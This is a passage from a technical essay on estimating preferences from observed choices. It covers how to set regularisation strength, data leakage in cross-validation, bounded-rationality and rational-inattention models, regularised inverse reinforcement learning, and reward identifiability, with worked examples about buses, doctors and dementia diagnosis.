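It isn't clear what should count as simple. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell hoped to later find rewards that were "easy to learn" as well as small. A single reward at the end of a long maze is simple to write down, but an agent learning by trial and error gets no guidance until it first reaches the end. Simplicity also doesn't separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

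Every estimator has a prior, since even leaving out the penalty amounts to using a uniform one. The analyst therefore has to assume something, which is the usual defence of a penalty. Whether small or sparse utilities are a good assumption about managers or doctors is a separate, factual question.

More data would help in the bus example. If the manager made choices in the same proportions with 1,000 buses, an analyst with the same Laplace or normal prior would use a λ a hundred times smaller, and the estimates would move close to −2.89 and −1.79. In the corridor example, the analyst's choice between C and the smoke would still depend entirely on his prior, even after a thousand more walks to the right.

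## Setting the strength of the penalty

Suppose a woman chooses A over B 10 times out of 10, and C over D 60 times out of 80. The value an analyst gives the regularisation constant λ determines which preference is estimated to be stronger.

Write d for the utility difference between the two options in a pair. If she follows the logit rule with σ at 1, she picks the better option with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If she picks it k times out of n, and the analyst puts a squared penalty on d, he maximises

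kd − n log(1 + exp(d)) − (λ/2)d²

The slope of this expression is zero when the pull of the data equals the pull of the penalty:

10 × (1 − P) = λd for A and B

80 × (0.75 − P) = λd for C and D

Each left-hand side is the number of choices times the gap between the observed share and the predicted one. The solutions are as follows:

| λ | d for A over B | d for C over D | Predicted share for A | Predicted share for C |
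|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | 1.10 | – | 75% |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 1.09 | 97% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 84% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 60% | 66% |

With no penalty, the equation for A and B has no solution, because P is below 1 for every finite d. Raising d always improves the fit, but the improvement soon becomes tiny. Raising d from 5 to 10 adds only 0.07 to the log-likelihood, so the computer's estimate of d depends mainly on when it stops searching.

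At λ = 10 the order has reversed, and the estimated preference for C over D is now larger than that for A over B. The penalty is the same for both pairs, but the woman made eight times as many choices between C and D. If both differences were 0.4, the model would predict a share of 60 percent for A and for C. The A–B choices would then pull their estimate upwards with a force of 10 × 0.40 = 4, which the penalty balances. The C–D choices would pull theirs with a force of 80 × 0.15 = 12, so it rises further, to 0.68. The estimates cross at λ = 3.1, where both are 0.92. As λ grows, the C–D estimate approaches four times the A–B estimate, even though she has never chosen B.

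Both orders are calculated correctly. This penalty amounts to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1/√λ. An analyst who sets λ at 10 assumes that most differences are smaller than about 0.3, and ten choices are too few to change his mind much. If he sets λ at 0.1, he expects differences of around 3, so ten out of ten is roughly what he would expect.

He can't simply copy λ from someone else's paper without checking whether it adds up the log-likelihood or averages it.

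### Cross-validation

Analysts usually set λ by cross-validation. They divide the choices into groups called folds, fit the utilities to all but one fold, and score the model by the log-probability it gives to the choices in the remaining fold. They repeat this for every fold and for a range of values of λ, then keep the value with the best total score.

This works badly on the woman's 90 choices. Suppose he leaves out one choice at a time. Whenever he leaves out a choice of A, the other nine choices in that pair are all for A, so a smaller λ always gives a better prediction. A λ slightly above 1 best predicts the C–D choices, but it raises their log-probability by only about 0.06 and lowers that of the A–B choices by more than 2. He therefore ends up with the smallest λ he tried. If that was 0.0001, his estimate for A over B is 9.3, which means that she would choose B about once in 11,000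 times, a more precise claim than ten choices can justify.

When the choices come from many people, the analyst also has to decide whether to leave out single choices or whole people. Suppose that eight people made the 80 choices between C and D, ten each, and that six always took C while two always took D. A flexible model could recognise each person from details such as age and postcode. If the analyst leaves out single choices, the model can predict each one from the same person's other nine, and he will conclude that he hardly needs a penalty. If he leaves out whole people, the model has to predict the choices of people who are not in the training data. Confident guesses based on age and postcode will often be wrong, so he will choose a larger λ.

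Leaving out single choices is reasonable if he only wants to predict further choices by the same eight people. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) draws this distinction for medical data, where a claim about new patients requires splitting the data by patient. The guide adds that the tuning folds should also keep the same groups intact whenever the model could exploit similarities within them.

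Researchers on travel choice have often made the mistake of splitting their data by trip. In *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice*, Hillel (2020) examined surveys in which people keep a diary of their trips. Someone who drives to work usually drives home, so the two trips are nearly identical. In a six-week diary, 92 percent of trips had a match by the same person or household, using the same mode of transport. When Hillel simulated splitting such data by trip, up to 96 percent of the trips in a typical validation fold had a match in the training data. All 13 machine-learning studies of complete travel diaries in an earlier review had split their data by trip.

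Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, show what this did to several models of London trips. Lower losses are better:

| Model | Loss in cross-validation by trip | Loss on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.676 | 0.693 |
| Random forest | 0.545 | 0.679 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.467 | 0.730 |
| Support vector machine | 0.579 | 0.823 |

Gradient-boosted trees looked best in cross-validation but did worse than plain logistic regression on the test set. One question in the slides is how the same leak affects the tuning constants. Presumably it favours settings that let a model memorise individual people, such as a λ that is too small.

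More recent work still finds that how the data are split has a large effect. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, compared a logit model with tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. On a Swiss survey about intercity travel, one of these networks, Mitra, beat the logit model by 14 percentage points of accuracy when the data were split by choice, but by only 5 points when they were split by person.

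### Marginal likelihood and hierarchical estimation

Another approach is to choose the λ under which the observed choices were most probable before anyone knew the utilities. This probability is the marginal likelihood:

P(choices | λ) = ∫ P(choices | d) × P(d | λ) dd

The integral averages the likelihood over the whole prior, so a very small λ no longer automatically gives the highest value. Such a λ spreads the prior over enormous utility differences, most of which would make 60 choices out of 80 practically impossible.

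For the woman's choices, the marginal likelihood is highest at a λ of about 0.08, which gives estimated utility differences of 3.5 for A over B and 1.09 for C over D. These estimates are believable, but the peak is flat because two utility differences are too few to show how widely such differences vary. The marginal likelihood stays within about a factor of two of its maximum for every λ from 0.005 to 0.5, and over that range the estimate for A over B falls from 5.8 to 2.1.

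A survey of many people gives the analyst more to go on. In hierarchical estimation, he assumes that each person's utility difference comes from a population with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates μ and τ along with the individual differences. Person i's penalty is then

(dᵢ − μ)² / (2τ²)

so λ is 1/τ², and the estimates shrink towards the population mean instead of towards zero.

If six of the eight people in the earlier example always choose C and the other two always choose D, they clearly differ, so τ is large and the penalty is weak. The same total of 60 choices of C could also come from four people who choose C seven times out of ten and four who choose it eight times. That is less variation than chance alone would usually produce, so the best estimate of τ is zero, the penalty is at its strongest, and everybody gets the same utility difference, 1.10. Because the totals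 are identical, the analyst can tell the two cases apart only if he knows who made each choice.

Market researchers use these methods because each consumer answers only a few questions. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser explain that when a consumer rates few products relative to the number of utilities to estimate, small changes in the answers can greatly change the unpenalised estimates. They describe ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty, as a remedy.

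Hierarchical estimation still depends on the analyst's judgement, because μ and τ need priors of their own. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* makes this point about hierarchical Bayes, the standard method for surveys that ask people to compare products. The paper proposes minimising a convex loss with no parameters that the analyst has to set. Both methods shrink individual estimates towards the population mean, but by different amounts, so their accuracy differs.

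### When both extremes are unstable

In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) tested how much λ matters when an algorithm learns a new reward function from very few demonstrations. Their simulated agents moved around a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One agent liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both, while all three valued the other materials equally.

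The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories from each of two agents, but only 1 to 100 from a third, whose rewards it had to learn. A squared penalty pulled each agent's rewards towards the average across agents. (The published loss function adds this penalty to the log-likelihood, which would push the agents' rewards apart, but the gradient has the correct sign.) Gleave and Habryka set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with five random seeds for each. They scored the estimated rewards by how well a policy based on them performed under the true rewards.

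With few trajectories, results varied a lot between seeds at λ = 0.01, as expected with a weak penalty, but also at λ = 1. Gleave and Habryka conjecture that such a strong penalty makes the estimate depend heavily on whichever trajectories the other agents happened to produce. The middle value had the lowest variance and the highest average score.

The choice of λ mattered less with more data. After about 20 trajectories, all three values gave nearly optimal policies, whereas the same method without shared information needed at least 50 even in its best run. This is good evidence that a roughly suitable λ can be enough, at least when the agents share most of their values. However, Gleave and Habryka could see that 0.1 was best only because they knew the true rewards, which someone studying real people would not know.

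### Checking the demand curves

When nobody knows the true utilities, an analyst can check whether the estimates imply plausible behaviour. If a train fare rises and nothing else changes, fewer people should take the train. A simple logit model predicts this whenever its cost coefficient is negative, but a neural network may not.

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, measured the share of trips for which a higher cost would lower the predicted probability of that mode of transport. They then penalised networks for getting the direction wrong, trying values of λ from 0.0001 to 100, and chose λ by weighing fit against plausibility on a validation set. These are their results for Chicago, with the version of the penalty that acts directly on the predicted probabilities. The fit is the average log-probability per test trip, so higher (closer to zero)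 is better:

| Data | Measure | Network, no penalty | Network with penalty | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trips | Fit | −0.676 | −0.672 | −0.713 |
| | Plausible responses | 88.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 trips | Fit | −0.750 | −0.736 | −0.760 |
| | Plausible responses | 66.4% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 trips, tested on the most expensive fifth | Fit | −0.678 | −0.622 | −1.013 |
| | Plausible responses | 31.7% | 85.7% | 98.4% |

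The penalty helped most when data were scarce or the test trips differed from the training trips. With 1,000 trips, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved both fit and plausibility. Beyond a certain point, however, a stronger penalty improved plausibility but worsened fit. For a similar penalty on the utilities, raising the strength from 0.1 to 100 worsened the log-likelihood by 4.8 percent and made only another 2 percent of responses plausible.

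With 10,000 trips, the log-likelihood generally fell as λ rose, although it barely fell for λ up to about 0.1. The small gain in the table is not much larger than the differences between training runs. The gains also varied across cities. With 1,000 trips in London, the penalty on probabilities made the fit slightly worse, while the penalty on utilities improved it.

Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the size of every response instead of its direction, which made the results worse. As λ grew, the demand curves flattened until travellers hardly reacted to cost. Such a model would pass a check that only flags demand rising with price, so the analyst should also check that demand falls noticeably as price rises.

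Except in the test on expensive trips, Feng and colleagues split the data at random by trip, so some of the networks' advantage in fit may come from the leakage that Hillel describes. The leakage is probably smaller here because they used at most 10,000 of the 81,086 London trips, which would have left out many matching trips.

If raising λ, which pushes the model towards falling demand, improves its predictions of new choices, that is some evidence that demand does fall. If predictions get worse as soon as λ rises, that is a warning that people may not be behaving as the penalty assumes. Feng and colleagues suggest that needing a larger λ to predict well could also be such a warning, but the opposite seems more likely.

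Later methods vary in how strictly they impose the rule. *DIM* (2025) penalises departures from the expected direction by comparing the network's responses with a straight line. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds behavioural constraints into the network's structure by copying how an older logit model groups similar alternatives. These constraints have no λ to set, but they hold even when they fit the data poorly.

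Wang and colleagues show why such checks are worth running even on accurate models. In a survey about wearable devices, the foundation model TabPFN predicted 67 percent of choices correctly, against 63 percent for a logit model. But TabPFN's predicted demand fell when the price rose for only 41 percent of test choices. For one device, TabPFN predicted that a 10 percent price increase would raise the market share by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit model predicted a fall of 4.8 points.

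If a penalty or constraint forces a model to give plausible responses, those responses don't show that its utilities are right. In the Chicago test on expensive trips, the logit model gave plausible responses 98 percent of the time but had by far the worst fit.

### Utilities that predict the same choices

Cross-validation can only distinguish between models that make different predictions. The woman was never offered a choice between A and C, so adding 100 to the utilities of both A and B would not change any prediction about her recorded pairs, or the score in any fold.

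A penalty will still produce an answer. Suppose the analyst penalises the four utilities instead of the two differences, with a constant that gives the same differences as λ = 0.1 in the first table. The penalty is lowest when each pair is centred on zero, so he gets 1.68 for A, 0.55 for C, −0.55 for D and −1.68 for B. If he makes the penalty a hundred times stronger, C ranks above A, at 0.34 against 0.20. Both rankings of A and C come entirely from the penalty, and no test on held-out choices within the two pairs could show this.

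This can affect quantities that people care about. Wang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of model by using the utility

β × cost + other terms + g(q)

where q is the list of probabilities predicted by the foundation model and g is a small neural network. Suppose that q contains enough information to work out the cost. The analyst could then add any number c to β and have g subtract c × cost, and every utility in the data would stay the same. Wang and colleagues prove that, under this condition and with a flexible enough g, a range of cost coefficients fit equally well.

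Something similar happened with real data, which met the condition only partly. When Wang and colleagues fitted β and g together on the Swiss travel survey, the implied value of an hour's travel time was 66 to 74 francs, compared with 92 in the plain logit model. Across their datasets, joint fitting was about as accurate as fitting β first and then freezing it, or up to 1.4 points more accurate. They recommend freezing β, which keeps the logit model's value of time exactly. This is a sensible convention, but as they acknowledge, the 92-franc estimate is then only as reliable as the logit model.

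Models can also fit the observed choices about equally well but give different forecasts of what would happen after a change. In *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rise in income. A standard model holds car ownership fixed when income rises, whereas theirs also lets people buy cars. Their model predicts existing choices about as well as standard models do, but gives different forecasts of how people would switch between modes of transport. To find out which forecast is better, an analyst would need data from a real change or a reason to trust one model's account of how income affects car ownership.

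### Reporting a range

*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) uses such penalties to predict how companies set prices, and describes the choice of regularisation as "a degree of freedom for the researcher". If a researcher reports results for only one value of λ, readers cannot see how much the results depend on that choice.

In the opening example, the analyst could report that the woman prefers A to B and C to D at every positive λ he tried, but that her preference for A over B is the stronger of the two only when λ is below 3.1. This limit corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.57, and someone with a utility difference of that size picks the better option 64 percent of the time. Readers can then accept or reject his conclusion that the first preference is stronger, depending on whether they think people are usually more decisive than that.

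Some signs that λ is too low or too high are visible without knowing the true utilities:

| Too little regularisation | Too much regularisation |
|---|---|
| Estimates keep growing the longer the computer searches | Estimates stay close to zero, or to the population mean, even for people with long records |
| The model fits the training data much better than it fits new people | The model fits even the training data badly |
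| Estimates change greatly when one person or a few choices drop out | Someone's estimate depends more on other people's choices than on their own |
| Predicted demand rises with price | Predicted demand hardly responds to price |
| Near-certain predictions rest on a handful of choices | Predictions miss frequencies that many choices have established |
| Cross-validation selects the lowest λ on the list | Preferences look strong mainly where there are many observations |

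None of these signs is conclusive. Gleave and Habryka found that estimates that vary between random seeds could mean either. Predicted demand may also rise with price because the data leave something out. If better hotels charge more and the data don't include quality, guests will seem to prefer higher prices, and a stronger penalty would only hide the problem.

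## Modelling a decision-maker who is noisy or limited

A doctor prescribes drug A to 80 percent of her patients with a condition and drug B to the rest, although their records look alike. To work out how much better she thinks A is, an analyst has to explain why she doesn't always choose it. One explanation is that departing from a default takes effort, so she does it only as far as the benefit justifies.

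This kind of regularisation is part of the decision model. Increasing its constant σ increases the estimated difference between A and B, because a noisier doctor would need a stronger preference to choose A four times out of five. Increasing the penalty constant λ has the opposite effect.

### A cost for leaving the default

Write D(a) for the default policy, which is the probability that she would pick option a without giving the matter any thought. The regularised decision-maker chooses the probabilities P(a) that maximise

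Σ P(a) U(a) − σ Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from D, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. To find the best P, define

P\*(a) = D(a) exp(U(a)/σ) / Z, where Z = Σ D(b) exp(U(b)/σ)

Taking logarithms gives U(a) = σ log(P\*(a)/D(a)) + σ log Z. Substituting this for U(a) turns the objective into

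σ log Z − σ Σ P(a) log(P(a)/P\*(a))

She can't change Z, and the remaining sum is the divergence of P from P\*, so she does best by choosing P\*. If all the options have the same default probability, D cancels out and P\* is the logit choice rule. As σ falls towards zero, her probability of picking the best option approaches one, and as σ grows, her choice probabilities approach the default.

As in the ordinary logit rule, utility appears only as U(a)/σ, so the same choices fit a utility difference of 1.39 with σ at 1, or 13.9 with σ at 10. An analyst comparing two doctors can't tell whether one has a stronger preference or is just less noisy unless their choices involve an outcome whose size he knows. For example, if A's only advantage is that it takes 10 minutes less to give, and the default favours neither option, then σ is 10/1.39, or 7.2 minutes, and he can express that doctor's other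 preferences in minutes. Watching sequences of decisions doesn't remove the problem, since doubling σ and every reward doubles every value in the soft Bellman equation and leaves the policy unchanged.

### What the default does to the estimate

To get the utility difference between A and B, the analyst subtracts the log odds of the default from the log odds of her choices, and multiplies by σ. Her choices have log odds of log(80/20), or 1.39. The answer depends heavily on the default:

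| Default share for A | Utility of A minus utility of B |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77σ |
| 50% | 1.39σ |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.81σ |

Suppose the hospital's ordering software preselects drug A, and a doctor with no preference between A and B would switch to B 10 percent of the time. A doctor who switches 20 percent of the time therefore prefers B, even though she prescribes A to most of her patients.

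An analyst can test this explanation if the hospital changes the software to preselect B. If the default for A drops to 10 percent and her utilities stay the same, she will prescribe A to about 5 percent of patients. If the software never affected her, she will keep prescribing it to 80 percent. Without such a change, the choice between 1.39σ and −0.81σ depends on what the analyst assumes about her habits.

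### Tastes, errors and the cost of information

Analysts who agree on the default can still disagree about whether σ measures unseen tastes, as in McFadden's model, or error. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, add a third reading by deriving the same formula from the effort it takes to get information, such as the doctor's effort to find out which drug is better for each patient.

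These readings have different consequences for a rule that all of these patients must get A. Suppose the default is even, so that A is worth 1.39σ more than B on average:

| What σ measures | Why some patients get B | Effect of giving them all A, by the doctor's own utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tastes | Something outside the records favours B | A loss of 0.22σ per patient |
| Error | She makes slips | A gain of 0.28σ per patient |
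| Cost of information | It wasn't worth checking thoroughly | A gain of 0.28σ per patient, plus the effort of checking |

If B's recorded utility is zero, free choice under unseen tastes is worth σ log(exp(1.39) + 1), or 1.61σ, and always using A is worth 1.39σ. If the B prescriptions are errors, her current choices are worth only 0.8 × 1.39σ, or 1.11σ. The last row assumes that somebody else has already established that A is better for these patients, because forbidding B would make no sense before anyone had checked.

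### Where a default comes from

In Matějka and McKay's model, the default results from the person's beliefs and the utility she loses by gathering information. The doctor starts with beliefs about how well each option will turn out. She can learn anything she likes before choosing, but loses σ in utility for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty, measured by its entropy. Her total loss is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to ask.

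Suppose that A is right for half her patients and B for the other half, and that the right drug is worth 1.39σ more than the wrong one. If she guesses, she is right half the time, which is worth 0.69σ on average. If she checks until she is certain, the result is worth 1.39σ, but checking reduces that by 0.69σ, so she is no better off than if she had guessed. Her best plan is to check enough to be right 80 percent of the time, which is worth 1.11σ, and checking reduces that by only 0.19σ.

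Matějka and McKay prove that such a person follows the rule P\* above, with D(a) equal to the overall share of decisions in which she expects to pick a. When nothing distinguishes the options in advance, the shares are equal and her choices follow the ordinary logit rule. But if A is right for 60 percent of her patients, her default for A is 67 percent. She then prescribes A to 89 percent of the patients it is right for, but B to only 67 percent of the patients it is right for.

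An analyst who assumed an even default would calculate that the right drug is worth 2.08σ to the first group and 0.69σ to the second, and would conclude that she cares three times as much about the first group as about the second, although she cares about them equally. If checking took twice as much effort, her default for A would rise to 80 percent. At the original level of effort, she would give everyone A without checking if A were right for at least 80 percent of patients.

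Under this model, the analyst can estimate the default from her overall share of A prescriptions, which equals it as long as she correctly anticipated the mix of patients she would see. He can also estimate it from patients for whom both drugs work equally well, since she should prescribe A and B to them in the ratio of their defaults. Matějka and McKay build on this with two tests that don't require knowing anyone's utilities. First, when two options lead to the same outcome, the ratio in which people pick them must not depend on what that outcome is. Second, when two options lead to different outcomes, the ratio must not depend on what the other options lead to. If people use at least three options, choices that pass both tests always fit the formula.

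The model also avoids the logit rule's problem with a second brand of the same drug. A doctor who knows that two brands are identical ignores the duplicate, so her chance of treating a patient doesn't rise when the pharmacy starts to stock it. A new option can also make her more likely to pick an old one, which no random-utility model allows. The new option might make a case worth looking into, and she then discovers that the old option was better than it seemed.

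To use such differences to find out which reading of σ is right, the analyst needs to see the doctor in more than one situation. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that if information can have costs other than the entropy cost, every random-utility model, including probit, has a costly-information model that gives the same choice probabilities, and the reverse. The version published in 2020 limits this result to one given set of initial beliefs. Adding an option changes what the doctor has beliefs about, so the two kinds of model can then give different choice probabilities.

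Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why unobserved tastes should follow a Gumbel distribution. They acknowledge that their own derivation depends just as much on the entropy cost. The derivation also needs care when circumstances change. If the doctor has a fixed amount of attention, rather than a fixed cost per unit of attention, σ is the value of a little more attention, which is probably higher in a busy week. An analyst who kept σ constant would infer that the doctor cared less about her patients whenever the clinic was full.

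### Regularised inverse reinforcement learning

In a sequence of decisions, the regularised agent pays a cost at every step. It maximises the expected value of

Σ βᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − Ω(P(· | sₜ))]

where Ω is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities, so that a mixture of two policies in a state always costs less than the average of their costs. The negative of the entropy, multiplied by σ, is one such function.

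Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this agent as the decision model for IRL. They rely on a proof by Geist and colleagues that the agent always has exactly one best policy, so the zero function no longer fits every record. With zero reward, the agent only minimises the regulariser. If the regulariser is entropy, the agent does this by picking every action equally often, so the zero function fits only people who choose completely at random.

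Ng and Russell ruled out the zero function by preferring rewards with a wide margin. Here its wrong prediction rules it out, which is a better reason to reject it if the decision model is true. But this no longer works if the analyst can choose the default freely. With a default of 80 percent for A, a doctor with no preferences, as the zero function implies, prescribes A to 80 percent of her patients.

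Jeon and colleagues also give a formula for a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. For the entropy cost, it is

r(s, a) = σ log P(a | s)

With these rewards, the agent's objective becomes minus the discounted sum of its divergences from the person's policy, and it can do no better than copy the person. The formula is easy to compute and needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. But consider what it gives for the bus company's manager, who replaced six of ten worn engines in the first month and one of the remaining four in the second:

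| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the engine | −0.51 | −1.39 |
| Run the bus as it is | −0.92 | −0.29 |

These rewards fit his choices exactly, as do constant costs of 2.89 for an engine and 1.79 for a month of repairs. But the rewards imply that an engine costs almost three times as much in the second month as in the first. They restate what he did, and would be useless for predicting what he would do if he kept the buses for a third month. The two sets of costs are related by reward shaping. Jeon and colleagues prove that shaping turns one solution into others, but leave open whether it produces all of them.

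The shape of the cost matters as well. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a different regulariser leads to a different reward function from the same behaviour. For two options with an even default, compare the entropy cost with a quadratic one, σ times the sum of the squared probabilities:

| Share for A | Utility of A minus B, entropy cost | Utility of A minus B, quadratic cost |
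|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41σ | 0.40σ |
| 80% | 1.39σ | 1.20σ |
| 99% | 4.60σ | 1.96σ |
| 100% | No finite value | 2σ or more |

The entropy and quadratic costs predict similar choices when preferences are mild but different choices when preferences are strong. Under the entropy cost, a person has some chance of choosing every option, however bad. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this a formal assumption. Under the quadratic cost, a person may never choose a bad option, in which case an analyst can tell that the option is bad enough to ignore but not how bad it is.

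Jeon and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with four actions, where they estimated the rewards with an extension of Fu and colleagues' adversarial method. When the expert used all four actions, the estimates matched the rewards given by their formula. When the expert never took two of the actions, an unrestricted network's estimates for those two differed from the formula, while those of a network that had to represent a probability distribution matched it. Under a quadratic cost, however, any reward lower than the formula's for an unused action would lead to the same behaviour.

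Jeon and colleagues' tests on simulated robots show that a method can imitate an expert well without learning rewards that can train new agents. With 100 demonstrations, their method matched the expert's score on three of four robots. But new agents trained from scratch on the recovered rewards did not properly converge on the expert's behaviour. They attribute this to the large variance that probability densities cause in continuous control. In a simpler task with eight possible directions of movement, the recovered rewards did work for new agents.

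### Planner, inverse planner and projection

In the inverse decision modelling of Jarrett and colleagues, a planner maps a decision problem and a set of parameters, such as utilities, beliefs and noise, to behaviour. An inverse planner maps observed behaviour to the parameters that best explain it. Applying the inverse planner and then the planner gives the projection, the best imitation of the observed behaviour that the chosen parameters allow.

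The parameters to infer need not be the utilities. A hospital may have a settled view of how bad a wrong diagnosis is, and want to know how far its doctors fall short of acting on that view. The analyst can then fix the utilities and infer the doctors' biases. If he fixes the difference between A and B at 1 and the default at even, for example, the inverse planner gives a σ of 0.72 for the doctor who chooses A 80 percent of the time. (A general impossibility result rules out inferring everything at once.)

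Jarrett and colleagues apply the framework to a decision-maker who is limited in what she believes as well as in what she does. She pays a cost for departing from her default actions, another for departing from a neutral view of how the world works, and a third for surprising changes in her beliefs. A constant sets the size of each cost, and its inverse is the trait they want to measure:

| Constant | Trait (its inverse) | When the constant is close to zero | When it is very large |
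|---|---|---|---|
| α | Flexibility | She always takes the best action | She follows the default |
| β | Optimism | She believes whatever is most favourable | Her view of the world is neutral |
| η | Adaptivity | Surprises cost her nothing | She avoids surprises at any price |

The constant α is the σ of the regularised decision-maker, and β here is unrelated to discounting. A negative β describes a pessimist, and a negative α describes someone who seeks out what she dislikes.

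The same mathematics describes optimism and choice. The doctor considers several models of the world and gives each a weight proportional to its neutral probability times exp(K/β), where K is the value of her action if that model is true. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and a test is worth 10 to her under one and nothing under the other. A neutral doctor values the test at 5. With β at 5, she puts 88 percent of the weight on the favourable model and values the test at 7.2. With β at −5, she values it at 2.8.

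### Two biases that look like one preference

Jarrett and colleagues tested the model on simulated diagnosis. Half the patients have a disease. At each step the doctor either runs a test or stops and gives a diagnosis. Each test has a reward of −1 and gives the right result 70 percent of the time. A correct diagnosis has a reward of 10 and a wrong one −36, so the ratio of wrong to correct is −3.60. The discount factor is 0.95.

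After two positive results in a row, the probability of disease is 84 percent. Declaring the disease at that point has an expected value of 2.9, while testing again has an expected value of 3.2, so an ideal doctor who knew the test's accuracy would test again. After a third positive result, the probability is 93 percent, and she should stop testing.

One simulated doctor was optimistic and overestimated how informative the tests were. Another judged the tests correctly but was averse to surprises, and so was content with less evidence. Both tended to diagnose the disease after only two positive results.

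Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which assumed that both doctors were perfectly rational, estimated a ratio of −2.70 for the first and −2.60 for the second, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is only 27, stopping after two positive results is worth 4.3 and testing again is worth 3.9, so a rational doctor would stop. The method therefore explained both doctors' haste as a weak aversion to being wrong, and it couldn't tell them apart. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the utilities at their true values and inferred β and η instead, the estimates distinguished the two biases.

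This is good evidence that a wrong decision model can turn a bias into a false preference. But the comparison favoured the bounded model, which had the true utilities and the form of decision rule that generated the data, while ordinary IRL had neither. An analyst studying real doctors might not know how much they mind a wrong diagnosis. If the analyst had to infer that as well as the biases, the doctors' haste could have at least three explanations, and the experiment didn't test whether the analyst could separate them.

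### The dementia study

The real data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which followed 1,737 patients at six-month intervals. The patients had normal function, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. After Jarrett and colleagues removed cases with no cognitive test result and cut each record off at the first missed visit, 1,626 patients remained, with a median of three consecutive visits each.

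The decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Jarrett and colleagues set the cost of a scan at 1, and the reward for becoming more than 90 percent certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. They then estimated how optimistic the doctors appeared to be:

| Patients | β | Weight on the more favourable of two equally plausible models, if their values differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 56.4% |
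| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 50.04% |
| Women | 920.70 | 50.03% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 50.01% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that doctors were significantly less optimistic about the last three groups, especially patients over 75, which they say agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk. The last column, which converts β into a measure that is easier to compare, supports only part of this conclusion. The doctors appear mildly optimistic overall and neutral towards each of the three groups. The differences between those groups are far too small to affect a decision, even though one β is nearly four times another.

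The comparison also depends on the fixed utilities. If doctors cared more about reaching a firm diagnosis in patients at high risk, the model could not represent that preference, and the preference could appear as a difference in optimism. This would be the reverse of the mistake in the simulated study.

### Descriptions of how people seem to decide

Jarrett and colleagues anticipate the objection that real doctors don't think this way. They say they make no factual claim about what goes on in a doctor's head. The parameters are an "as-if" interpretation, meaning the doctor behaves as if she had this much optimism or flexibility. On this view, the analyst is fixing a standard for comparison, not making an assumption about the doctor.

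They accept that such a description is worthless if it fits badly, so they checked how well the model predicted doctors' decisions in data it had not seen. Its calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for black-box models and 0.23 to 0.24 for models that inferred only utilities. On a measure of precision and recall, where higher is better, it scored 0.77 and the others scored between 0.78 and 0.81, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model's simple structure therefore reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

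That is enough to defend the model as a summary of behaviour. But if summarising behaviour is all that matters, ordinary IRL made no error in the simulated study, because both doctors behaved as if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis were 2.6 or 2.7 times the reward for a correct one. Jarrett and colleagues object that this misses the "two distinct underlying reasons" for the doctors' haste, which makes sense as an objection only if those reasons are facts about the doctors.

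They also propose using the method to audit doctors and to identify diagnoses that may have come too late. For this, it matters which description is true. A hospital could correct an optimist's mistake by telling her how accurate the test is, but this would not help a doctor who was averse to surprises, because she already knew.

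## Finding out which utilities the data can determine

A woman usually takes the bus to the park instead of the tram to the market. She may enjoy the ride, or she may dislike the bus and put up with it because she loves the park. Suppose an analyst watches her for ten thousand days and correctly assumes that she follows the logit rule with σ at 1 and no discounting. He will know almost exactly how often she takes the bus, but both of these sets of rewards will still fit:

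| | Bus ride | Tram ride | Time in the park | Time at the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the ride | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She likes the park | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In both rows, the trip to the park is worth 1 in total and the trip to the market is worth 0, so she takes the bus on 73 percent of days. But suppose the operators swap routes, so the bus goes to the market and the tram to the park. If she likes the ride, she will still take the bus on 73 percent of days. If she likes the park, the bus trip is now worth −1 and the tram trip 2, so she will take the bus on only 5 percent of days.

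Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one utility function. Here they would not.

### Level, scale and reward shaping

As with single decisions, choices determine the rewards only as multiples of σ, and adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the choices unless the person can make the sequence longer or shorter.

Reward shaping is the ambiguity behind the bus example. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define

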